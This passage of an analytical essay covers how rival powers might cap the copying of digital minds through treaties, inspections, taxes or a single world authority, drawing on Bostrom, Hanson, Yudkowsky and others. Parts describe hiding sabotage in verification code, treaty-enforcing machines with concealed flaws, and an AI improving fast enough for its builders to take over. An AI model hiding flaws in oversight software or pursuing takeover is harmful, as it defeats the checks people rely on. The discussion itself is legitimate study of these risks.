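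Bostrom thinks the number of uploads might double in days or less. But a 4,096-fold increase takes 4,096 times the computing. If a cheat has to build its computers, and its factories double their output only every ten months, the second row is closer to the truth. Limits on hardware are therefore valuable even if some hardware gets past them, because they give inspectors time. They give much less time if the cheat already has many computers doing other work. A power that uses 1 percent of its computing for digital workers could have a hundred times as many by switching the rest to them, without making any new chips.

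Extra workers can also be detected because they lower wages. If a power with 1 percent of the workforce doubles its copies every month and they all look for jobs, the wage in the example falls from 5 dollars to about 4.66 in four months, and somebody would notice a 7 percent drop. A cheat who only wants wages would have trouble hiding for a year. The more dangerous cheat keeps its copies off the labour market and has them do research or design weapons.

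### Inspectors, payments and outsiders

The inspectors would have to look inside computers. Bostrom and Shulman argue that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house digital minds, including privately owned machines, because someone could otherwise create, copy or torture a mind without anyone else knowing. They suggest a digital inspector that gets full access, reports whether a crime is taking place and then discards its memories of everything else. Its source code could be public so that every party could check how it works. However, cryptography might make some things easier to hide.

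A copy willing to die for its clan doesn't fear punishment, so Bostrom and Shulman suggest that sanctions may have to target the group's goals or the creators of its members. They also note that such a group could spread across several countries, and then no single state could do much to it.

Some powers would need to be paid to join a cap. Suppose three powers would each get 10 under a cap. Without the cap, the power with the best chip factories would get 13 and the other two would get 2 each. It will refuse the cap, although the three would have 30 between them instead of 17. If the weaker two each pay it 2, it gets 14 and they keep 8 each. The payments have to continue as long as the cap does, because a power that has received all the money has no reason to keep complying. Paying a state to hold back also gives other states a reason to build factories and threaten to use them.

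A bloc can protect its wages from outsiders fairly easily. If workers elsewhere cost 2 dollars an hour, a tax of 3 dollars on every hour of their work keeps the bloc's wage at 5 dollars. But the bloc still shrinks relative to everyone else. If its population stays fixed and outsiders double every month, a bloc with 90 percent of all copies loses its majority in just over three months. With 99 percent it takes less than seven months, and with 99.9 percent about ten. Recruiting nearly every remaining outsider therefore delays the loss only by months.

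To last longer, the bloc has to deny outsiders the means to grow, mainly chips, energy and land. That might be possible on Earth if the members control most chip factories, but it gets much harder once outsiders can reach space resources. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a society with access to those resources could quickly dwarf societies without it. They think a race to become overwhelmingly strong may be more likely than an immediate attack, because a power that is far ahead can easily coerce others.

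Bostrom concludes that a local power can't control evolution for long. It can regulate its own population, but selection then acts between powers, and those that restrain themselves lose ground until they give up their policies or no longer matter. The exception is when defence is easier than attack, because a power that restrains itself could then keep its wages and way of life even as its share of the world fell towards zero.

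### Cartels, birth limits and arms treaties

Companies that agree to limit output are tempted to cheat, as are powers that agree to limit copies. The economists Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed the research on cartels in 2006 and found that cartels lasted about five years on average. Many collapsed within a year, while others lasted for decades. Cheating destroyed some, but they concluded that new competitors and changing conditions were bigger problems.

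The oil exporters' organization, OPEC, has faced both overproduction by its members and competition from outside producers. It first set production quotas in 1982, and the political scientist Jeff Colgan found that its members' combined output exceeded them 96 percent of the time from then through 2009. Saudi Arabia cut its own output from about 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to about 3.5 million in 1985 to support the price. It then gave up and pumped more, and the price roughly halved within a year. Meanwhile, high prices had paid for new fields in the North Sea and Alaska. OPEC produced about half of the world's oil in 1973 but less than a third in 1985.

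OPEC survived all this because its members can't double their output every month. A member that cheats may sell 10 or 20 percent more than its quota, which annoys the other members but doesn't threaten them. Cartels have also lasted longer when they could absorb outsiders' output. De Beers dominated the sale of rough diamonds for most of the twentieth century, partly by buying stones from mines it didn't own. The International Tin Council tried to support prices in a similar way for almost thirty years. It ran out of money in 1985, partly because Brazil had never joined and had greatly expanded its mines.

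China's one-child policy, which ran from about 1980 to 2015, shows how much force a birth limit can involve even within a single state. Parents who broke the rules often had to pay more than a year's income. In 1983 alone, officials recorded about 21 million sterilizations and 14 million abortions. The policy accounts for only part of the fall in births, since the average number of children per woman had already dropped from nearly six in 1970 to fewer than three by the end of the decade. De la Croix and Gosseries object to coercive limits because they restrict freedom and can undermine their own goal.

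Many parents in China hid their children. The 2010 census found about 13 million people without official registration, or 1 percent of the population, many of them born outside the birth limits. Missing 1 percent of a human population hardly matters, but if 1 percent of digital minds escaped registration and doubled every month, they would outnumber all the others within seven months.

Arms treaties are closer to what independent powers would need, and inspection seems to have made a large difference. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles within four years while inspectors from each side watched the other. The 1972 convention against biological weapons had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop such weapons.

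Even the inspected treaties did not last. The United States left the missile treaty in 2019, five years after it first publicly accused Russia of a violation. New START, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed 18 inspections a year, expired in February 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation. States can also leave lawfully. North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. That treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, and a population of copies that doubled every month would grow eightfold in that time.

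Assadi's more encouraging example is the campaign against CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted trade in them with countries that stayed out, and rich members later paid poorer ones to comply. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined. But emissions of one banned gas began to rise again after 2012. Scientists did not report the rise until 2018, and they took another year to trace much of it to eastern China. The emissions then fell, and the ozone layer could withstand the delay.

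So the record supports agreements on things that grow slowly and can be counted. Digital minds would be harder to count than missiles and could multiply far faster than any of these goods. But past treaties relied on human inspectors and voluntary compliance, and future powers might have better tools for monitoring and enforcement.

### How technology could make agreements easier

Assadi distinguishes several obstacles that technology might remove. Leaders sometimes misjudge the consequences of a dispute, as they did in 1914, and AI advisers could help them think more clearly. Other failures happen because each side has secrets it can't safely reveal. For example, the United States might struggle to prove that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike without showing an enemy how to destroy them. Certain cryptographic methods let one party prove a statement without disclosing anything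 else. A power might use them to prove that its computers run no more than the permitted number of minds, while keeping its research secret. The proof would cover only declared computers, so inspectors would still have to look for undeclared ones.

A separate problem is that countries may not keep their promises. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and they divide the disputed resources 60-40. The stronger country may use its share to become stronger still and then demand more. Assadi mentions a proposal to make countries deposit large sums when they sign a treaty and forfeit the money if they break it. In the example with payoffs of 10, 18 and 2, a power that gives the next period a weight of only 0.4 would normally cheat. A deposit of 7, forfeited one period after it cheats, is just enough to stop it. But no deposit deters a power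 that expects to own nearly everything by the time the others notice.

Rivals might also enforce their treaty with a jointly built machine, which Bostrom and Shulman call a treaty bot. It could follow the agreed rules even if one of its makers later changed its mind. But one side might hide a flaw in it. Assadi cites a 2015 programming contest in which entrants had to hide sabotage in software for checking nuclear warheads. The winning program altered how much of the data the check examined, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country could have used this trick to get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. The winning method might have failed in a programming language that allows mathematical proofs of what a program does, but people can still disagree about what such a proof means.

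Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the less skilled party design the bot and the more skilled party inspect it, since the less skilled party is less able to hide anything in it. This works only if the less skilled party can build a good enough bot. They are more confident that AI will help enforce agreements than that it will help rivals reach them. A party may still threaten to walk away to get better terms, and such threats sometimes go wrong. The same tools could help criminals and cartels keep their promises to each other.

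Some writers go further and expect advanced AI systems to cooperate almost perfectly by showing each other their code. Assadi isn't convinced. If these systems resemble today's neural networks, they may learn little more from each other's code than a person would from a colleague's brain scan. Technology could also favour deception over openness, and he thinks it is too early to be confident either way.

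His last reason for hope is that people may come to want more similar things. An extra dollar matters less to a rich person, so rich rivals have less to gain from fighting over money. Moral disagreements may also shrink if they rest on factual mistakes, or if careful reflection tends to lead people to the same conclusions. He points out that the argument about money depends on a feature of human psychology that could change. It seems especially weak for reproduction. A mind that wants as many copies of itself as possible may value the billionth as much as the first, and unrestricted copying makes such minds more common. A cap would slow their spread while it lasted, which is a good reason to agree on one early.

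### Whether such a treaty would be a singleton

A treaty to limit the number of fast-copying minds would need inspectors who could enter every large computing centre, act within weeks or days, and keep outsiders from growing. It would also have to stop members from leaving, or at least from copying freely once they left. An organization that could do all this would closely resemble the stable alliance of leading powers that Bostrom counts as a singleton.

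It could still differ a great deal from a world state. The members might keep their own armies, taxes and laws, and decide by unanimous vote what the inspectors may look for. Assadi admits the boundary is fuzzy. He isn't sure whether the United States was one state or many between 1781 and 1789, when the Articles of Confederation loosely bound the former colonies.

The speed of copying probably determines whether a reproduction treaty can let its members leave. If hardware is scarce and populations take years to double, an ordinary treaty with a right to leave might work, because the other members would have time to respond. If populations double every month and spare computers are plentiful, a member that leaves can become stronger than all the rest before they agree on a response. The treaty then works only if nobody can leave it, and such a treaty differs from a singleton mostly in name.

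## A single world authority as the remedy, and its risks

A treaty that nobody can leave is close to what Bostrom thinks a civilization may need if it wants to keep what it values. He reached that conclusion in several steps:

1. By default, the traits that help agents multiply differ from the traits that make life worth living.
2. It doesn't help if only some people refuse to compete, because those who do compete gradually replace them.
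3. That leaves two remedies. People can stop purely competitive agents from appearing, or they can change the rules so that agents who enjoy life also do well.
4. Nobody can reliably stop competitive agents from appearing.
5. A power that changes the rules only in its own territory falls behind powers that don't.
6. So only a singleton can change the rules for good.

Bostrom supposes that the traits evolution favors may differ from the traits that are valuable. He says there is no strong reason to believe or reject this, so his conclusion is conditional. His case against prevention is stronger, because minds change as they learn, and stopping this might require banning individual experimentation. He calls the result a "fossilized world" and thinks it undesirable in itself. Prevention can still help in particular cases, for example through a law against building powerful AI with goals hostile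 to human values.

The claim that there are only two remedies is weaker. Shulman's Eudaimonians compete first and act on their values later, and a community with strong enough defences can ignore its rivals. If either strategy works, good values can survive without changing the rules for everyone.

Bostrom also considers what would happen if people did nothing and a general war broke out. Advanced minds might be able to commit permanently to an alliance and prove that they had done so, so rival coalitions would bargain for their support. Some agents who enjoy life could get lasting protection from the winning side. But a permanent winning coalition would itself be a singleton, and he would rather create one without a war.

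### Taxes, subsidies and bans

Bostrom would ban only the most dangerous kinds of agent. For the rest he prefers to tax competitive ways of life and subsidize enjoyable ones, so that people still outsource their thinking where this is most productive. The tax could be small. Take the earlier lineages, one growing at 5 percent a year and the artists at 4.5 percent. If the authority taxes the faster lineage's wealth and gives the money to the artists, both grow equally fast when

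yearly tax rate = growth gap × artists' share of total wealth

With equal fortunes, the tax is 0.25 percent a year. If the artists own a tenth of all wealth, it falls to 0.05 percent, or 5 cents on every 100 dollars.

Deciding who qualifies is much harder. Once money goes to agents who seem to enjoy life, selection favours those who use the fewest resources to convince the tax office that they do. The office might also have to distinguish a conscious mind from an unconscious program that manages its affairs equally well, and nobody knows how to do that.

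Most competitive agents could remain untaxed, because Bostrom wants to protect the total resources of those who enjoy life, not their share. Suppose those who enjoy life own 90 out of 100 units. If unconscious robots raise the total to 1,000 and the share of those who enjoy life falls to a fifth, they have 200 units and are better off. A falling share harms them only if the robots take resources that would otherwise have gone to them.

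### Acting before competition changes people

Assadi points out that competition can change what people value. If people stop competing later, they will use their altered values to choose a future. Even if nobody's values change, those who want a world authority may no longer be powerful enough to create one.

Suppose agents who enjoy life own 90 percent of all wealth, and founding an authority requires the consent of those who own two thirds of it. If the wealth of the agents who enjoy life grows half a percentage point a year more slowly than everyone else's, they lose their two-thirds majority after about 300 years. At the growth rate of Hanson's machine workers, growing a tenth more slowly means a gap of about 8 percentage points a year, and they lose the majority after 18 years.

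But an early authority has to write rules before people know which ones they need. Assadi notes that choosing the future takes coordination and a great deal of knowledge about long-run consequences, and he leaves open whether anyone can have that knowledge.

A singleton also has to prevent the same competition inside itself. No outside rival could overtake it, but Bostrom says it must also regulate its internal affairs so that nobody within can overthrow its constitution. Competition among its own officials is harder to prevent. An official who spends every evening seeking promotion will tend to outrank one who goes home to her children, so the authority could end up in the hands of the kind of people it was meant to restrain. Choosing officials by lot, as ancient Athens often did, would remove this advantage, though some of those chosen would be less competent.

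### A few rules or a complete plan

None of the problems that Malthusian competition creates requires an authority that decides what everyone produces.

| Problem | A limited power that could address it | What people still decide for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Wasteful races for unowned resources | Recording and enforcing claims | How to use, buy and sell what they own |
| Wages that fall to running costs | Requiring an endowment for each copy | Which copies to make, and what work they do |
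| Loss of values that don't help growth | Taxes and subsidies | How to spend their income after tax |
| Torture of digital minds | Inspecting computers | Everything else they do with their computers |

An authority that allocated everything would also have to replace prices, which now signal what is scarce. The case against an unregulated market is no reason to attempt this. Even a singleton could keep to the minimal background role that Bostrom allows for.

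An authority with few rules may still need enormous power. To enforce endowments or prevent torture, it needs access to any computer that could run a mind. Bostrom sees an advantage in a minimal singleton's ability to intervene later if some development turned out badly, but this means that it could also choose to abandon its restraint.

A constitution might make such a change difficult. In *Singletons Rule OK* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests that a singleton could be something like an operating system for the galaxy, with basic rules that only a vote of 80 percent of the population could change. A little over a fifth of voters could then stop the authority from extending its powers, but could also stop everyone else from correcting a mistake.

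Yudkowsky thinks a good future needs some worldwide rules because otherwise a sadist could torture vast numbers of minds in a remote star system. A commenter, Russell, replied that a hundred neighbours could point giant lasers at the culprit and make him stop. Yudkowsky answered that they couldn't tell from outside what his computers were doing. Russell thought a healthy society could demand verifiable accounts of how people use their resources. This might work among neighbours who agree to inspections, but someone would still have to force the sadist to accept them.

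### Tyranny without an exit

Caplan describes the worst case in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), which Assadi quotes. Under a totalitarian world government, the elite would have no freer country to compare with their own. The government could not borrow ideas from outside, but it would not need to, because it could stagnate without falling behind. Caplan thinks stagnation could even make it more stable, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than avoiding only the changes that threaten the regime.

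Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He lowers this to 0.1 percent if the number of countries doesn't fall, and raises it to 25 percent if it falls to one. He admits that these figures involve a lot of guesswork, but the difference between them shows how much he relies on having many countries as a safeguard.

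Bostrom lists several ways in which other states limit the damage a bad one can do. They may overtake it or invade it, its people may emigrate, and its reformers can point to better societies abroad. A bad singleton removes all these protections. The effect on the long run can be very large. If a government has a chance *a* each year of becoming a tyranny, and a tyranny has a chance *b* each year of ending, then

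long-run share of time under tyranny = a / (a + b)

Suppose *a* is 0.1 percent. If pressure from other countries makes *b* 2 percent, people live under tyranny about 5 percent of the time. If *b* is only 0.01 percent because there are no other countries, the figure is about 91 percent, even though good governments fail no more often than in the first case.

Technology could push *b* even lower. Tyrannies have often softened after their founder died, but Assadi notes that indefinite life extension would let leaders stay in power forever. He mentions life extension as a way for people to keep control of their future, but it would help a dictator keep control just as much.

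When another commenter on *Singletons Rule OK* cited Lord Acton's dictum that absolute power corrupts absolutely, someone replied that Acton was writing about humans, and that an AI wouldn't become corrupt in the way people do. The same person conceded that trusting the humans who set up the AI is not simple. If they give it their own ambitions, it could be a tyrant without becoming corrupt.

### Stagnation and lasting mistakes

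A well-meaning authority can also decay. Assadi mentions Hanson's concern that organizations rot over time, much as bodies age and software deteriorates. Competition normally replaces old organizations with younger ones, but nothing would replace a world government.

Bostrom answers that a good singleton could maintain many different societies under its rule. Companies could compete for customers and regions for residents, so people would still find out which arrangements work. This would preserve much of the benefit of competition if people could move freely and the authority tolerated regions that did better without its advice, but a bad authority would have little reason to allow either.

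People could also require the authority to renew its mandate. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay published by Forethought, recommends reauthorization clauses for major international laws, particularly on digital rights and space resources. But such a clause is hard to enforce against a body that nobody can overpower. It would have to be built into how the authority makes decisions, for example as a goal of a machine that enforces the rules.

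A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that uncertainty about morality favours a singleton, or single world authority, because it can dissolve itself if people change their minds, while nobody can recall a wave of self-copying colonists. This is a strong argument for having some authority before the first probes leave, but it applies only to an authority willing to give up power, and the authorities people most want to dissolve would be the least willing to do so.

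### The struggle to create it

Yudkowsky was replying to Hanson, who had warned against "total tech wars". In a total war, each side believes the other will accept nothing but complete victory, so it puts everything into growing and fighting and tolerates little dissent. Yudkowsky thought an AI might improve so quickly that whoever built it could become a singleton. He thought this would be a fact about technology, and that the builders could use their position without hurting anyone.

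In the comments, Hanson agreed that people might want a singleton if they could choose the kind they got, but he worried about the war it might take to create one. He wrote that when a group tells the world it is building an AI that will take over, this sounds like a declaration of total war. Yudkowsky objected that he cooperated with other people every time he shopped at a supermarket, and that his project had not yet stabbed anyone in the throat.

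Hanson compared the situation to a human about to step on an ant. The human may not think of this as war, but the ant will, and the human could get badly hurt if he has underestimated it. So even a plan that can't succeed may be dangerous, because rivals have to respond before they know whether it will. Another commenter pointed out that surrender would be acceptable if the AI treated everyone equally, whether or not they had helped to build it. A promise of equal treatment would remove much of the reason to fight, but only if rivals believed it.

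Hanson also said that he might join Yudkowsky's coalition if he came to share Yudkowsky's assumptions. Much of their disagreement was therefore about whether one group could suddenly get far enough ahead to seize control. If no group can, trying to do so would probably lead to a long and destructive conflict.

Bostrom acknowledges that creating a singleton by force could be harmful, but says that trying to prevent one can also do harm. He thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. If so, rejecting every proposal for one may leave its creation to whoever first gains a decisive lead. An authority that people agree on beforehand could share the benefits more evenly.

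### An authority that fears its own colonies

In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson objects to what a world government would do once it existed. He also expects global governance to become much stronger over the coming centuries, because human organizations have kept growing and few people want to shrink them. Such a government might regulate economic competition, limit population and keep people's values from drifting. A single independent colony could undo all of this by growing without limits and eventually outcompeting industries at home.

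The authorities would therefore want tight control over colonies, but distance makes this very hard. Colonists can't take part in decisions as equals unless everyone waits for their messages. One lasting failure of control can also cancel all the successes. If each colony has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of escaping control, the first escape takes about 10,000 years on average with ten colonies, but only about a century with a thousand. Hanson concludes that the authorities may be strongly tempted to ban interstellar colonization beyond some manageable limit. He predicts a long conflict between them and rebels who want to expand.

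One reader wondered how even a ban could hold. He wrote that thousands of people a year escape from North Korea despite the strictest emigration rules in the world, and asked what kind of tyranny it would take to reduce that number to zero forever. The comparison exaggerates the difficulty, because launching a starship takes far more equipment than crossing a river at night, but the ban would still have to hold for as long as the government lasted.

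A ban could also waste far more than the race it was meant to prevent. In the worst case calculated from Dai's model, rivals would burn 98 percent of the roughly 4 billion galaxies within reach, leaving about 80 million. A government that kept everyone in the Milky Way would give up every other galaxy. It would also leave humanity at a great disadvantage against expanding aliens, although Hanson doesn't expect to meet any for roughly a billion years.

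Bostrom had considered the problem of distant colonies in a footnote. A singleton could give all its colonists a basic desire to obey its laws and to pass that desire on to their descendants. It could delay widespread colonization until it could do this reliably, and then keep raising its safety standards so that the chance of defection approached zero. This proposal anticipates Forethought's nightwatchmen. It answers Hanson's objection if the technology works, but a cautious government could always decide that the technology isn't safe enough yet.

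### Comparing the two errors

People could create a central authority they didn't need, or they could fail to stop competition that they could have stopped. In an example from *Beyond Existential Risk*, small terrorist groups have acquired weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero. But it would also reduce diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, which would make civilization 5 percent less valuable at all later times. The essay divides the effect of a choice into two parts:

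change in expected value = (change in chance of survival × value of the future without the choice) + (chance of survival with the choice × change in the future's value)

If the future is worth 1 without a world government, creating one adds 0.01 in expected value by removing a small risk of extinction but subtracts 0.05 through a permanent but mild mistake, for a net change of −0.04. The government would be worth having only if it removed more than 5 percentage points of risk.

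For value erosion, the comparison depends on three probabilities. Let *q* be the chance that unrestrained competition destroys nearly everything of value, and *e* the chance that an authority would prevent this if it were going to happen. Let *t* be the chance that the authority becomes a permanent tyranny that destroys just as much. Creating it is the better choice if

t < qe / (1 − q(1 − e))

The table shows the highest acceptable chance of tyranny for some invented values.

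| Chance that competition ruins the future | Authority would prevent this 25% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7% | 5.3% | 9.1% |
| 20% | 5.9% | 11% | 18% |
| 50% | 20% | 33% | 47% |

Caplan estimates a 25 percent risk of tyranny in a world with one country. At that level of risk, an authority is worth having only if competition is very dangerous and the authority works fairly well. His estimate may be too high for a limited authority with strong safeguards. However, the table assumes that a tyranny is no worse than an empty universe. Tyranny under a dictator who wanted people to suffer could be worse than that, and some outcomes of competition could be too.

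Assadi gives a reason to expect that efforts to prevent value erosion have a low chance of success. He measures the problem's tractability by how much the best achievable effort would reduce its probability. People who take the danger seriously often do so because they think leaders have little power over the course of history. If they are right, they should also doubt that leaders can stop value erosion. He thinks promoting coordination among many powers may be more promising than promoting a world government, which would increase the risk of global tyranny.

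Bostrom doesn't conclude that people should start building a singleton now. He treats current policy as a separate question, since a singleton would reduce some risks and increase others, including the risk of a permanent global tyranny.

People who wait can still create a world authority later, but they may be unable to get rid of one once it exists. According to *Beyond Existential Risk*, people will also probably come to understand evolutionary forces well enough to coordinate against them. Waiting therefore makes sense while competition is slow and nobody can leave the solar system. It becomes much riskier once minds can copy themselves within days, or once someone is ready to launch a probe that nobody could catch.
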